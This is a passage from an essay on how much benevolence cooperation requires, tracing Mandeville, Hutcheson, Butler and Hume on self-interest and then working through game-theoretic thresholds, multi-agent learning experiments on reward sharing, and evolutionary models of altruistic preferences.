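Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician living in London, gave self-interest a more positive role. In the poem at the start of *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), a hive prospers because its members are vain, greedy and dishonest, and their demand for luxuries keeps millions at work. The bees complain about the cheating until Jove makes them honest. Trade then collapses, and the few bees that remain move to a hollow tree. Parkin suggests that the book's revival of Hobbesian arguments may be one reason Cumberland's treatise appeared in full English translation in 1727.

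Mandeville thought that selfish people need enforcement. He wanted laws against crime, and skilful politicians to turn private vices to public benefit. He also claimed that lawgivers had first taught people to restrain their appetites by flattering them, so that what people call virtue rests on pride. Pride might make Anna send the purse, since Mandeville allowed that people can enjoy admiring themselves in private. But a proud person usually wants to be admired by others, and Anna could use the coins to buy a coat that would impress them.

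Francis Hutcheson answered Mandeville in his *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725). He argued that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of benevolence as immediately as they perceive beauty, whether or not they benefit from it. If two people do us the same service, one out of goodwill and the other for profit, we gain equally from both but feel differently about them. Mandeville's theory has trouble explaining why our feelings differ.

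Hutcheson also argued that benevolence must be disinterested. Offering Anna money to care about the stranger gives her a reason to act as if she cares, but it can't make her care. He wrote a formula for mixed motives, in which an action's public good is (*B* + *S*) × *A*, where *B* is the agent's benevolence, *S* is self-love, and *A* is ability. Subtracting the part due to self-love shows how virtuous the action was. Anna's hope of heaven doesn't count against her if she would have returned the purse anyway, but if she returns it only because of that hope, she has done the right thing without showing any benevolence.

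This explains well why calculated kindness is worth less than real kindness, but it doesn't make real kindness any stronger. Hutcheson compared benevolence to gravity, which reaches every body but weakens with distance, so Anna's benevolence would be near its weakest toward a stranger. A moral sense would make her disapprove of herself for keeping the coins, but she might still keep them. Hutcheson accepted that laws need sanctions to counter self-interest.

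Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, thought that people had exaggerated the conflict between self-love and benevolence. In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), he distinguished self-love, the general desire to be happy, from desires for particular things such as food, honour or a friend's recovery. He argued that nobody can be happy without wanting something in particular, and that benevolence is one such want. Helping a neighbour therefore needn't conflict with self-love any more than pursuing a career or revenge does. Hume later made the same argument, writing that selfish and social feelings are "no more opposite than selfish and ambitious, selfish and revengeful, selfish and vain". He added that even a miser who lends out his income at interest has spent it on gratifying his avarice.

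Butler's argument shows that Anna can be both benevolent and happy. It doesn't show that she will be happier without the coins, which depends on how much she wants them and how much she cares about the stranger. Butler held that conscience has authority over the other motives. He thought that duty and interest coincide for the most part in this world, and always do once we include the afterlife. He also admitted that when people reflect calmly, they can't justify to themselves a course that they believe will make them unhappy. So Anna's conscience requires her to return the purse, but Butler relies on the afterlife to assure her that she won't regret it.

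Butler later denied that benevolence is the whole of virtue. In a 1736 dissertation, he argued that people condemn fraud and injustice even when they would increase overall happiness. If Anna is poor and the stranger is rich, the coins would do more good in her hands, so a purely benevolent person might keep them.

### Hume on the limits of kindness

David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), rejected the view that people are thoroughly selfish. He thought that few people love any one person more than themselves, but that just as few have selfish feelings that outweigh all their kind ones together. He cited as evidence that most men who control a family's money spend the largest part of it on their wives and children.

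But this kindness is partial, and Hume thought it almost as bad for a large society as selfishness. Anna may give her children's payoffs a weight near 1 and the stranger's a weight near 0. If the coins would buy her children shoes, her kindness to them is another reason to keep the coins. Hume thought possessions cause most of the trouble because they are scarce and, unlike health or peace of mind, can be taken and enjoyed by someone else. He concluded that "benevolence to strangers is too weak" to make people leave each other's possessions alone.

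Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume considers a case much like the purse. Someone has lent him money in secret and wants it repaid in secret, to conceal the lender's wealth. Hume asks what motive he himself has to repay it.

Hume argued that self-interest and concern for reputation can't explain honesty, because people would then stop being honest whenever those motives were absent. Concern for the public can't explain it either, because if a loan is secret, nobody can follow the borrower's bad example and the public has nothing at stake. He also thought that people paying their debts rarely consider the public interest, and that there is no such passion as "the love of mankind, merely as such".

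The remaining natural motive is kindness towards the lender, and Hume lists cases in which it would fail to motivate repayment. The lender might be an enemy, a miser who will never use the money, or a debauchee whom it would harm. The borrower's own family might need it. Hume adds that if kindness were the basis of property, our duty to leave people what they have would hardly exceed our duty to give to them. Anna has no duty to give a rich stranger 100 coins, so kindness alone can't explain why she must let him keep 100 coins he already owns.

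The motive for repaying a loan cannot simply be respect for honesty either. Hume held that an action is virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous motive, so there must already be some good motive for repaying before people can respect repayment as honest. He concluded that the sense of justice comes from education and convention.

Hume also described a world in which people would not need justice. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he supposes that everyone "feels no more concern for his own interest than for that of his fellows", which is a *w* of 1 for everybody. Promises would then be pointless, because my neighbour would help me without one unless it hurt him more than it helped me, and in that case I would stop him myself. The stranger wouldn't ask Anna for a promise, and if she needed the coins more than he did, he would want her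 to have them.

Universal benevolence would therefore do even more than Cumberland claimed, since people would have no use for promises or property. Hume found something close to it in families, and especially in marriages. But he also noted that religious enthusiasts had often tried holding all goods in common, and that the "returning or disguised selfishness of men" had driven them back to private property. He gave no details, but the two adjectives suggest different ways to fail. Returning selfishness is a failure of the retention test, since generous people stop being generous. Disguised selfishness is closer to a failure of the invasion test, since selfish members live off the generous ones.

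### Two rowers and two farmers

Hume thought kindness was too weak to restrain self-interest, so he looked to self-interest to restrain itself. We each see that it is in our interest to leave the other's goods alone, provided the other does the same. Once each of us knows that the other sees this, we have what Hume calls a convention. He compares us to two men rowing a boat, who pull together "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Conventions grow slowly, as people suffer from breaking them and come to expect others to keep them. Hume thought that languages and money began in the same way.

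Hume's two rowers don't need a sovereign or any affection for each other to row together. Their position is like the stag hunt, because if one stops pulling while the other continues, the boat goes in a circle.

Hume's two farmers have a harder problem. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow, so we would both gain if I helped you today and you helped me tomorrow. But I have no kindness for you and know that you have none for me. Once I have helped you, you will have nothing to gain by helping me, so I leave you to work alone, and we both lose our harvests. This is the donation game played in turns. Kindness would solve it, but Hume thought only omnipotence could cure human selfishness and ingratitude.

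Hume's solution is the promise. Someone who says "I promise" accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to perform. You now help me with my corn because you want help next year, from me or from others who have heard how you behaved. Hume says people can learn to serve each other in this way without any real kindness. But the penalty is an external sanction that depends on somebody finding out, so it does not protect the stranger's purse.

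Hume knew that the sense of common interest is weaker in a large society, where people don't see that each breach of the rules does harm. They do notice when others are unjust, and through sympathy with the victims they come to disapprove of injustice in general, including their own. Hume thought this sympathy too weak to control the passions by itself, but praise and blame from parents and politicians strengthen it, as does people's concern for their reputation. He objected to writers who trace all morality to politicians, a description that fits Mandeville, though Hume named nobody. He argued that people with no moral feelings to begin with wouldn't understand words like "honourable".

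On this account, Anna's upbringing protects the purse. Hume thought parents could instil a sense of honour so early and firmly that it would be almost as strong as the deepest principles of human nature.

Hume also imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but the rules of justice would not apply, and only our compassion would restrain us. His own example of benevolence without any sanction from the other party is discouraging. Europeans, he wrote, had imagined themselves to be in this position towards the Indians, and had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity".

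### The sensible knave

At the end of the *Enquiry*, Hume returns to the secret crime. His "sensible knave" agrees that society needs rules of property and that honesty is generally the best policy, so he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". He would keep the purse, but he is more careful than Hobbes's Foole, because he doesn't defend covenant-breaking openly and cheats only when he stands to gain a lot without noticeably damaging society.

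In the *Treatise*, Hume had argued that every individual gains from justice on balance, because without it society would dissolve. The knave can accept this and still steal, because stealing one purse won't dissolve society. Hume's argument, like Cumberland's, doesn't rule out free-riding.

Hume admits that it would be hard to satisfy anyone who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, but he offers three considerations. Honest people have an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and they value a clear conscience. Knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation often give in to some tempting chance and lose everyone's trust for good. And even a knave who never gets caught has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

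The point about getting caught is the only one likely to persuade the knave himself, and its strength depends on how well he can tell which frauds are safe. Suppose that each secret fraud gains him 100, and that discovery would lose him 3,000 through lost trust. Cheating then benefits him on average only if the chance of discovery is below 1 in 30. Someone who can't reliably tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk may do better never to cheat. This is a good argument against most frauds, but not against keeping the purse, because Anna can be almost certain that nobody will find out.

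Hume's other two considerations motivate only people who already share his feelings. Anna passes the incentive test if keeping the purse would disgust her more than the coins would please her. The knave feels no such disgust, and Hume says only that he has lost "a considerable motive to virtue" and that we can expect him to act accordingly.

Hume does give selfish people a reason to wish they were different. He asks what desire a man would choose as the foundation of his happiness if he could design his own character. Every desire brings pleasure when it succeeds, but benevolence is also pleasant to feel and to remember, and it attracts goodwill, whereas ambition and avarice attract envy. This may be the best case anyone in this debate made for Cumberland's claim that benevolence makes each person happiest. But Hume thought most people already believed the claim and wished to be generous,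 and that they fail in their duty to society "because they do not feel themselves such". Seeing the advantages of kindness doesn't make them kind, just as Hutcheson's bribe could not make Anna care about the stranger. Parents can train a child to be ashamed of breaking her word, and she may then return the purse out of shame even if she doesn't care about its owner.

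## Game theory: how much benevolence cooperation requires

Hume thought benevolence towards strangers was too weak to keep people honest, but he didn't say how strong it would have to be. We can calculate that for a game with known payoffs.

When Anna helps Ben in the donation game, she loses *c* and he gains *b*. If she gives his payoff a weight of *w* relative to her own, she prefers to help when *w* is greater than *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is 1/3 whether or not Ben cooperates. If he cooperates, Anna compares 2 + 2*w* for cooperating with 3 − *w* for defecting, and if he defects, she compares −1 + 3*w* with 0. Two players with *w* above 1/3 therefore both prefer to cooperate, even without promises, trust or any prospect of meeting again.

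Because the threshold is a ratio, no fixed amount of benevolence is enough for every case. Anna needs almost none to phone the fire brigade when a stranger's house is burning, because the call takes her a minute and may save the house. Returning the stranger's purse requires a *w* above 1, because the coins are worth as much to her as to him. In most thefts, too, the goods are worth about as much to the thief as to the owner, which may be why Hume thought kindness a poor basis for property.

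Two papers express the same threshold in other units. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures the smallest fraction of everyone's total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make a best outcome for the group an equilibrium. For the donation game, this fraction is 1/2. Because the total includes Anna's own payoff, she then counts hers one and a half times and Ben's half a time, so she values his payoff 1/3 as much as her own. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep, while giving the rest to each other, if cooperation is to be each player's best choice whatever the others do. For the donation game, this level is 3/4. Anna then keeps 3/4 of her own rewards and receives 1/4 of Ben's, so she again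 values his payoff 1/3 as much as her own.

In other prisoner's dilemmas, the value of helping depends on what the other player does, so there are two thresholds for *w*. Taylor's *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), which argues that people don't need a state to cooperate, shows that benevolence can turn such a dilemma into a different game without solving it. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If Ben defects, Anna loses 1 by helping him and he gains 4, so a *w* of 1/4 is enough for her to help. If Ben cooperates, Anna gains 2 by exploiting him and he loses 3, so she needs a *w* of 2/3 to resist. If both players have a *w* of 1/2, each will help if the other won't, but would rather leave it to the other. This is the game of Chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the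 other will swerve.

If we raise the payoff for mutual cooperation to 4 and for mutual defection to 2, the thresholds swap. With a *w* of 1/2, the players now cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. This makes it an assurance game, so they need to trust each other. In both versions, cooperation is best regardless of the other's choice only when *w* is above 2/3.

### Adding people up or averaging them

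In a public goods game, each of *n* players can put 1 into a common fund. An organiser multiplies the fund by *m*, a number between 1 and *n*, and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Anna gets *m*/*n* back from her own contribution, so it costs her 1 − *m*/*n*, and each of the other players gains *m*/*n*. If she adds up their gains, she prefers to contribute when

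*w* > (*n* − *m*) / ((*n* − 1)*m*).

If she cares about the others' average payoff instead, she counts their gains as only *m*/*n* altogether, and the condition becomes

*w* > (*n* − *m*) / *m*.

When the organiser doubles the fund, the thresholds are as follows.

| Players | Net cost to Anna | Gain to each other player | *w* needed if she sums | *w* needed if she averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
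| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 24 |
| 500 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.499 | 249 |

If Anna sums the others' payoffs, the size of the group hardly matters once it is large. She gives up nearly 1 and the others gain nearly 2 in total, so a *w* of 1/2 is always enough. If she averages their payoffs, the weight she gives each person shrinks as the group grows. In a group of 50, even a *w* of 1, which sounds like complete impartiality, gives each of the other players a weight of only 1/49, when cooperation requires about 0.49.

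This difference settles part of an old argument. The economist Mancur Olson claimed that even an altruist has no reason to contribute to a public good in a large group, because nobody would notice the benefit. Taylor calls this "nonsense". He argues that each contribution must have some effect, since otherwise no number of contributions could provide the good, and that an altruist compares her cost with the sum of the benefits to everyone, "or some other sort of aggregate". Taylor is right about the sum, but his argument does not hold for every aggregate, because an altruist who averages the benefits behaves as Olson claimed.

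Averaging weakens cooperation less if Anna cares less about herself as she cares more about the group. Apt and Schäfer describe a model in which a player gives a weight of 1 − β to her own payoff and β to the average over everyone, herself included. Anna then contributes if β is above 0.75 in the group of five and above 0.98 in the group of 50. At a β of 1 she values everyone equally, however large the group. The problem therefore arises when a player averages the others' payoffs and keeps full weight on her own.

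Published figures can also make cooperation in large groups seem to require more benevolence than it does. Willis and colleagues extend the donation game to more players by dividing each cooperator's gift of 3 equally among the others. The share of their own rewards that players can keep and still cooperate falls from 3/4 with two players to 3/5 with three and 1/4 with ten. But the *w* needed stays at 1/3, because each cooperator still gives up 1 to bring the others a total of 3. The kept share falls only because each player has to hold a stake in more players' rewards.

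Willis and colleagues find that if the players stand in a circle and each can help only the next one, they can each keep 3/4 of their payoff, however many players there are, provided they give the rest to the one player who can help them. If we read these shares as motives, Anna needs to care only about the person she can help. Cumberland asked for benevolence towards all rational beings, far more than this game requires. If helping instead brings the full 3 to every other player, as in the version Apt and Schäfer analyse, cooperation becomes easier as the group grows. With eleven players, the threshold is 1/30.

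### Small temptations and unequal players

Apt and Schäfer also find games in which adding a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's own is not enough to sustain cooperation, however large the multiple. One is the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource.

Suppose Anna and Ben fish the same lake, and each hour of fishing earns 12 minus the total hours the two of them fish. Their combined earnings are highest when they fish 3 hours each, earning 18 each. If Anna then stays out six minutes longer, she gains 0.29 and Ben loses 0.30, so she would stop at 3 hours only if the weight *w* she puts on Ben's earnings were above 0.97. To deter her from staying one extra minute, *w* would have to be even higher. A tiny amount of overfishing barely reduces their combined earnings, because it mostly moves money from Ben to Anna. Any *w* below 1 therefore leaves her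 some reason to overfish.

The resulting damage can be small, though. Selfish players would each fish for 4 hours and earn 16. With a *w* of 1/2, they fish for about 3.4 hours and earn about 17.6, which recovers most of what they would lose by being selfish. A threshold is a good guide when people either help or don't, but when they can vary how much they help, it wrongly makes partial benevolence look useless.

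The calculations so far treat a coin as worth the same to everybody. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object that maximising a plain sum of payoffs may demand extreme sacrifices. For example, a healthy person would have to give a kidney to a stranger who gains more than the donor loses. They propose that players care about the logarithms of payoffs instead, so that proportional changes matter.

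Logarithms need positive payoffs, so suppose Anna and Ben each start the donation game with 2 coins. If Anna defects while Ben cooperates, she ends with 5 coins instead of 4, and he ends with 1 instead of 4. Under the logarithmic formula, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a *w* of 0.16. If the players start with 10 coins each, Ben's loss is proportionally smaller and the threshold is 0.28. It approaches 1/3 as they get richer. But weighing proportional losses also makes Anna less willing to help a defector. Starting with 2 coins, she would lose half of what she has, so she would help only if her *w* were at least about 0.76. At a *w* of 0.2, she therefore cooperates only if she expects Ben to cooperate too.

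### How far benevolence replaces trust

In the stag hunt, a selfish Anna needs to be 7/8 sure that Ben will hunt the stag before she does so herself. Suppose she gives his payoff a weight of *w* and believes he will hunt the stag with probability *p*. If he does, joining him is worth 9 + 9*w* to her, and hunting hares is worth 8. If he hunts hares, hunting the stag alone gives her nothing and him 8, which is worth 8*w*, while hunting hares alongside him is worth 7 + 7*w*. She should hunt the stag when

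*p* > (7 − *w*) / (8 + 8*w*).

The probability she must assign to Ben cooperating falls from 0.875 when *w* is 0 to 0.54 when *w* is 0.5, and to 0.375 when *w* is 1 and she values Ben as much as herself. If she thinks he is equally likely to cooperate or not, a *w* of 0.6 is enough for her to cooperate.

Even so, benevolence doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If Anna is sure that Ben will hunt hares, going after the stag lowers her payoff by 7 and raises his by only 1, so she will hunt hares too unless her *w* is above 7. Two people who care about each other as much as themselves can keep hunting hares for years because each correctly expects the other to.

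In other stag hunts, benevolence does remove the bad equilibrium. In one that Willis and colleagues analyse, a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 and the defector gains 2, so a *w* above 1/2 makes cooperation best whatever the other player does. On Apt and Schäfer's measure, neither stag hunt needs any benevolence, because the good outcome is already an equilibrium among selfish players. Their measure requires only that the players could settle on the good outcome, whereas Willis and colleagues want to guarantee it.

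### When kind players still get it wrong

Five neighbours share a blocked drain. Clearing it costs whoever turns up 1, and each neighbour gains 3 if anyone does it. If they all have a *w* of 1, they all want exactly one person to turn up, but they can't talk to agree on who. If they all follow the same rule, the equilibrium is for each to go with a probability of about 0.49. Exactly one neighbour then turns up about 16% of the time, two or more turn up about 80% of the time, and nobody turns up about 3% of the time.

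Selfish neighbours would do worse, with nobody coming 25% of the time, so benevolence helps a good deal. But it doesn't settle who should go. Willis and colleagues make the same point with a three-player game about paying taxes, in which the government wastes money if it collects too much. The players' combined payoff is highest when exactly two of them pay. Since all three have the same choices and motives, caring about each other equally, however much, doesn't determine which one should hold back. They need a signal or an agreement, which might be as simple as taking turns.

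Benevolent people can also be wrong about what is good for each other. A selfish player of the donation game needs to know only her own payoffs, but a benevolent one must also know the other player's and be able to compare them with hers, which Taylor admits is already a strong assumption. Suppose Anna and Ben both have a *w* of 1, and each believes that helping brings the other 3 when it brings 0.5. They both help, and each ends up with −0.5, whereas two selfish players would have got 0. Greater benevolence makes this mistake more likely, because the more benevolent Anna is, the smaller the benefit to Ben she has to expect before she helps.

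Very strong mutual altruism creates a different conflict. Taylor's pure altruists, who care only about the other's payoff, both cooperate, but each would most like to be the only one cooperating. The same happens in the donation game when *w* is above 3, because Ben's loss of 1 from cooperating then matters more to Anna than her own gain of 3.

This does no harm as long as Anna has to accept Ben's help. But if each can refuse, Anna loses 3 by refusing and Ben gains 1, so with a *w* above 3 she refuses whatever Ben does, and he does the same. They both end up with 0, although both would have preferred 2 each. This is another prisoner's dilemma, caused by generosity instead of selfishness. People who fight over the bill usually have a *w* well below 3, but the example shows that more benevolence isn't always better. Cooperation in this game works best when *w* is between 1/3 and 3.

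Taylor also asks what happens when people care about each other's satisfaction as well as their payoffs. Anna is pleased that Ben is pleased that she is pleased, and so on. This is harmless between two benevolent players. If each gives the other's satisfaction a weight *v* below 1, each further step adds less, and they act as if *w* were equal to *v*. Taylor's example instead pairs a kind player with a spiteful one. The kind player wants to please someone who enjoys seeing her lose, and the spiteful player wants to upset someone who enjoys seeing him win, so both try to lower their own payoffs. Each cooperates because doing so lowers their own payoff, though both would have preferred mutual defection.

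### Kindness and the threat of punishment

Selfish players who meet repeatedly can cooperate because they fear being punished if they don't. Benevolence reduces the temptation to cheat, but it may also weaken the threat of punishment. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayal.

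To see how this can happen, suppose Anna and Ben can also harm each other. The payoffs in each round are now as follows (Anna's first).

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects | Ben harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −6, 0 |
| **Anna defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | −4.2, −0.5 |
| **Anna harms** | 0, −6 | −0.5, −4.2 | −4, −4 |

For selfish players, mutual harm is an equilibrium of a single round, because a player who stops harming while the other continues falls from −4 to −4.2. The players can therefore threaten to harm each other forever after any defection, and neither would gain by stopping alone. A defector gains 1 now but loses 6 in every later round. Later payoffs are weighted by the discount factor, which is what a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. The chance of another round plays the same role. Selfish players can cooperate if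 the discount factor is at least 1/7.

If both players now have a *w* of 0.1, Anna stops harming Ben even while he is harming her. She loses 0.2 by stopping, but he gains 3.5, which she counts as 0.35. Mutual harm is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the players' worst credible threat is a return to mutual defection. By her own valuation, Anna now gains 0.7 by defecting from cooperation, and mutual defection leaves her 2.2 worse off in each later round. She cooperates only if the discount factor is at least 0.7/2.9, or about 0.24.

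| *w* | Threat that holds up | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | mutual harm | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | mutual harm | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | mutual defection | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | mutual defection | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | mutual defection | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | none needed | 0 |

Up to a *w* of about 0.057, benevolence makes cooperation slightly easier, because the players are less tempted to defect and the threat still works. Beyond that point the threat stops working, and the discount factor needed for cooperation more than doubles. It doesn't fall back to the level selfish players need until *w* reaches 0.2. Above 1/3, the players need no threat, since neither wants to defect from mutual cooperation even in a single round.

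I chose these payoffs to make the effect visible. It requires that a player who leaves mutual harm do nearly as badly as one who stays, and that mutual harm be much worse than mutual defection. In the plain donation game, players have no harsher threat than mutual defection to begin with, so benevolence only helps. The discount factor needed for cooperation there falls from 1/3 for selfish players to 0.24 at a *w* of 0.1. The example also allows only one kind of punishment, a permanent return to an equilibrium of the single-round game. Players who also punish those who fail to punish might restore a harsher threat. Povey's Oxford thesis, *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (2011), reaches a conclusion similar to Bernheim and Stark's from a model in which players punish in sequence.

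Altruism can also invite exploitation. Suppose Ben is selfish and can spend his savings on a holiday, which gains him 2 but will cost him 6 when the rent is due. Anna can rescue him by paying 3. If she is selfish, she won't, so Ben stays at home. But if her *w* is 0.7, she values saving him from the loss at 4.2, so she will pay. Ben knows this and takes the holiday. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* adds that an altruist may do something undesirable in advance to discourage this. Anna might put her money in an account she can't touch, at a cost of 1. Ben then stays at home, but she is 1 worse off than if she were selfish, and she can't help if he gets into trouble through no fault of his own.

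Taylor describes a more encouraging effect in repeated games. Some selfish people will cooperate as long as enough others do, and a few altruists can get them started. In a group of ten neighbours, for example, two might contribute to a shared garden whatever happens. A third will contribute if at least two others do, a fourth if at least three do, and so on. All ten end up contributing, but without the two altruists nobody would. The other eight are not benevolent. They contribute because they expect the others to stop contributing if they stop, but that threat alone couldn't have started the cooperation.

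Taylor doubts that altruism has much effect when the stakes are high. If people were altruistic enough, he argues, we wouldn't see so many collective problems unsolved. But the thresholds suggest that an unsolved problem is evidence that benevolence was too weak for that problem, or that people failed to coordinate, and not that they don't care about each other. People who all had a *w* of 0.3 would still defect in the donation game, and people with a *w* of 1 could still leave a drain blocked.

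### Measuring the threshold in longer games

In many situations, nobody can write down a payoff table. In fishing, for example, today's catch changes how many fish there are next month, and people can cooperate in many ways. Researchers model such cases as Markov games, in which players act many times and their actions affect the situation they face next. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the threshold for these games by having artificial agents learn to play them.

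They first trained each agent only on its own rewards, so that most would settle into selfish habits. They then made the agents exchange a growing share of their rewards, and looked for the smallest share at which the group did about as well as it ever would. This is a demanding test because the agents have to unlearn their selfish habits.

In *Commons Harvest*, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when fewer are left, and not at all once a patch is bare. When each agent valued every other agent's reward at 1/3 of its own, the group collected 295 apples on average. At a weight of 0.4 it collected 540, and higher weights brought no further improvement. In *Clean Up*, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing directly. The group collected about 3,650 apples at a weight of 1/3, 4,170 at 0.4 and 4,610 at 0.5. Willis and colleagues therefore put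 the threshold between 1/3 and 0.4 in *Commons Harvest* and between 0.4 and 0.5 in *Clean Up*, once we convert their figures into *w*.

These estimates are rough because each rests on five training runs with quite varied results. The threshold for learners also depends partly on their past training, whereas in the donation game it depends only on the payoffs. Agents that had learned to play alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, reached cooperation with slightly less concern for each other, though more slowly.

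More benevolence didn't fully solve the problem in *Commons Harvest* either. Even when all seven agents worked for the group's total, they collected fewer apples than one trained agent playing alone, so they would have done better if six of them had stayed out of the way.

A third game, *Externality Mushrooms*, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everybody. Eating either kind makes more of it grow. Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish agent does better by eating green ones, because the others later eat the new green mushrooms and it shares the reward. Agents trained together from the start ate mostly red mushrooms because the benefit of eating green ones came too late for them to learn it. Agents that started alone and gained companions one at a time ate more green ones, and making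 them exchange rewards didn't raise the group's total reward.

### Who pays the cleaner

Exchanging rewards gives agents the same incentives as benevolence but different payoffs. After training in *Clean Up*, one agent cleaned full time and picked no apples. It still did reasonably well because the exchange gave it a share of every apple the others picked. A benevolent agent with the same priorities would also have cleaned full time but received nothing.

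Willis and colleagues prefer exchange for this reason. In their earlier paper, they propose that agents sign a contract to share their rewards, and they reject motives built into the agents because these "may not be rational to adopt". Selfish players of the donation game would sign, since they would then get 2 each instead of 0. But the contract needs enforcement, for which they suggest courts, computer code or concern for reputation.

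A player whose *w* is above the threshold needs no contract. We can use game theory to prove that Anna won't defect while her *w* is 0.4, because defecting would make things worse by her own valuation. But the proof assumes that her *w* stays the same, so it doesn't show whether she would pass the retention test.

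## Evolutionary theory: whether benevolent motives survive selection

Game theorists usually take a player's motives as given. Economists and biologists have also asked where motives come from and which of them would spread. A model in which only behaviour evolves, with some agents born to cooperate and others to defect, leaves motives out, because an agent that cooperates by reflex has no motive, benevolent or otherwise.

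Robert Frank in 1987, and Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari in 1992, included motives in their models using what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. Each agent inherits its preferences from its parents or from people it imitates, and chooses what it prefers. Those choices determine material payoffs, and agents with higher material payoffs leave more descendants or attract more imitators. If Anna enjoys seeing Ben do well, her enjoyment affects her choices but does not itself count toward her material payoff.

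*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews three decades of this work. Its standard is close to the invasion test. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone has it, its holders earn more on average than rare newcomers with any other preference.

Agents who always help in the donation game fail the invasion test when they meet others at random and nobody can see anyone's motives, because they earn 1 less than selfish agents. An agent with a *w* of 0.3 survives because its *w* is below the threshold of 1/3, so it never acts on its concern in this game and earns as much as a selfish agent. It would start to lose ground if it also played games in which its concern was strong enough to make it help, such as one where giving up 1 brings the other player 10.

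### Meeting one's own kind

Random meeting is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that each agent meets one of its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets someone at random. *r* measures assortment, the tendency of cooperators to meet each other more often than by chance. If altruists who always help make up a share *p* of the population, an altruist's partner is another altruist with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, while a selfish agent's partner is an altruist with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. The difference is *r*, so altruists receive *rb* more benefit on average, where *b* is the benefit of being helped, but they always bear the cost *c* of helping. Their net advantage is therefore *rb* − *c*.

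In a population that is 90% altruists, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Assortment *r* | Altruists earn | Selfish agents earn | Altruists' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 2.70 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.76 | 2.16 | −0.40 |
| 1/3 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.35 | 0.50 |

The last column would be the same if only 10% were altruists. Altruists spread when *r* is above 1/3 and disappear when it is below, however common they are.

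The biologist William Hamilton published Hamilton's rule in 1964. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) states the rule as saying that altruism will evolve if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the genetic relatedness between the helper and the recipient, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *c* is the loss to the helper. Altruism can spread through help to relatives because they tend to have inherited the same trait from the same ancestor.

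Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, calculate *r* for several ways in which people might meet. For full siblings who each take after one parent at random, it is 1/2, and for half-siblings it is 1/4. Selection would therefore favour helping a full sister in the donation game but not a half-sister. Upbringing can work like genes. If each child copies a parent with probability ρ and otherwise copies a random adult, *r* between full siblings is ρ²/2. Even if only one child in five copies a random adult, *r* falls to 0.32, just below what the donation game requires. *r* can also be positive between unrelated people. If business schools teach their students how to treat a partner, and a share of graduates go into business with a former schoolmate, *r* equals that share.

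Hamilton's threshold for *r* is *c*/*b*, the same as the threshold for *w* in the previous section. An agent's *w* determines what it will choose, while the population's *r* determines whether agents who choose that way will leave descendants. An agent that helps everyone (*w* = 1) dies out in a population with no assortment, and one that helps nobody (*w* = 0) dies out among full siblings.

If agents face many such games with different costs and benefits, selection favours those who help exactly when *rb* exceeds *c*. An agent does this when its *w* equals *r*, so the best *w* between full siblings is 1/2. A sister with a *w* of 1 would give up 1 to bring her brother 1.2, even though at an *r* of 1/2 his gain counts for only 0.6. Selection favours valuing another person exactly as much as oneself only when *r* is 1, as it is between clones.

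Agents who can tell relatives from strangers do even better if they care about relatives and ignore strangers. Alger and Weibull draw this conclusion from their model, in which the same person would be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in a large anonymous market. Hume described people as doting on their children and caring little for strangers, which is roughly what this reasoning predicts.

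Group selection, the idea that groups of altruists outgrow groups of selfish agents, works by the same arithmetic. Suppose one group of 100 has 90 altruists, another has 10, and members meet at random within their own group. Altruists earn 1.7 and selfish agents 2.7 in the first group, compared with −0.7 and 0.3 in the second. Selfish agents earn 1 more than altruists in each group, but across both groups the average altruist earns 1.46 and the average selfish agent 0.54, because most altruists live among altruists. The implied *r* is 0.64, so the difference of 0.92 equals 0.64 × 3 − 1.

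This advantage fades if the groups stay as they are, because the altruists' share shrinks within each group. It lasts only if some process keeps recreating differences between groups, such as groups breaking up and re-forming around relatives or like-minded people.

### A moral motive that isn't benevolence

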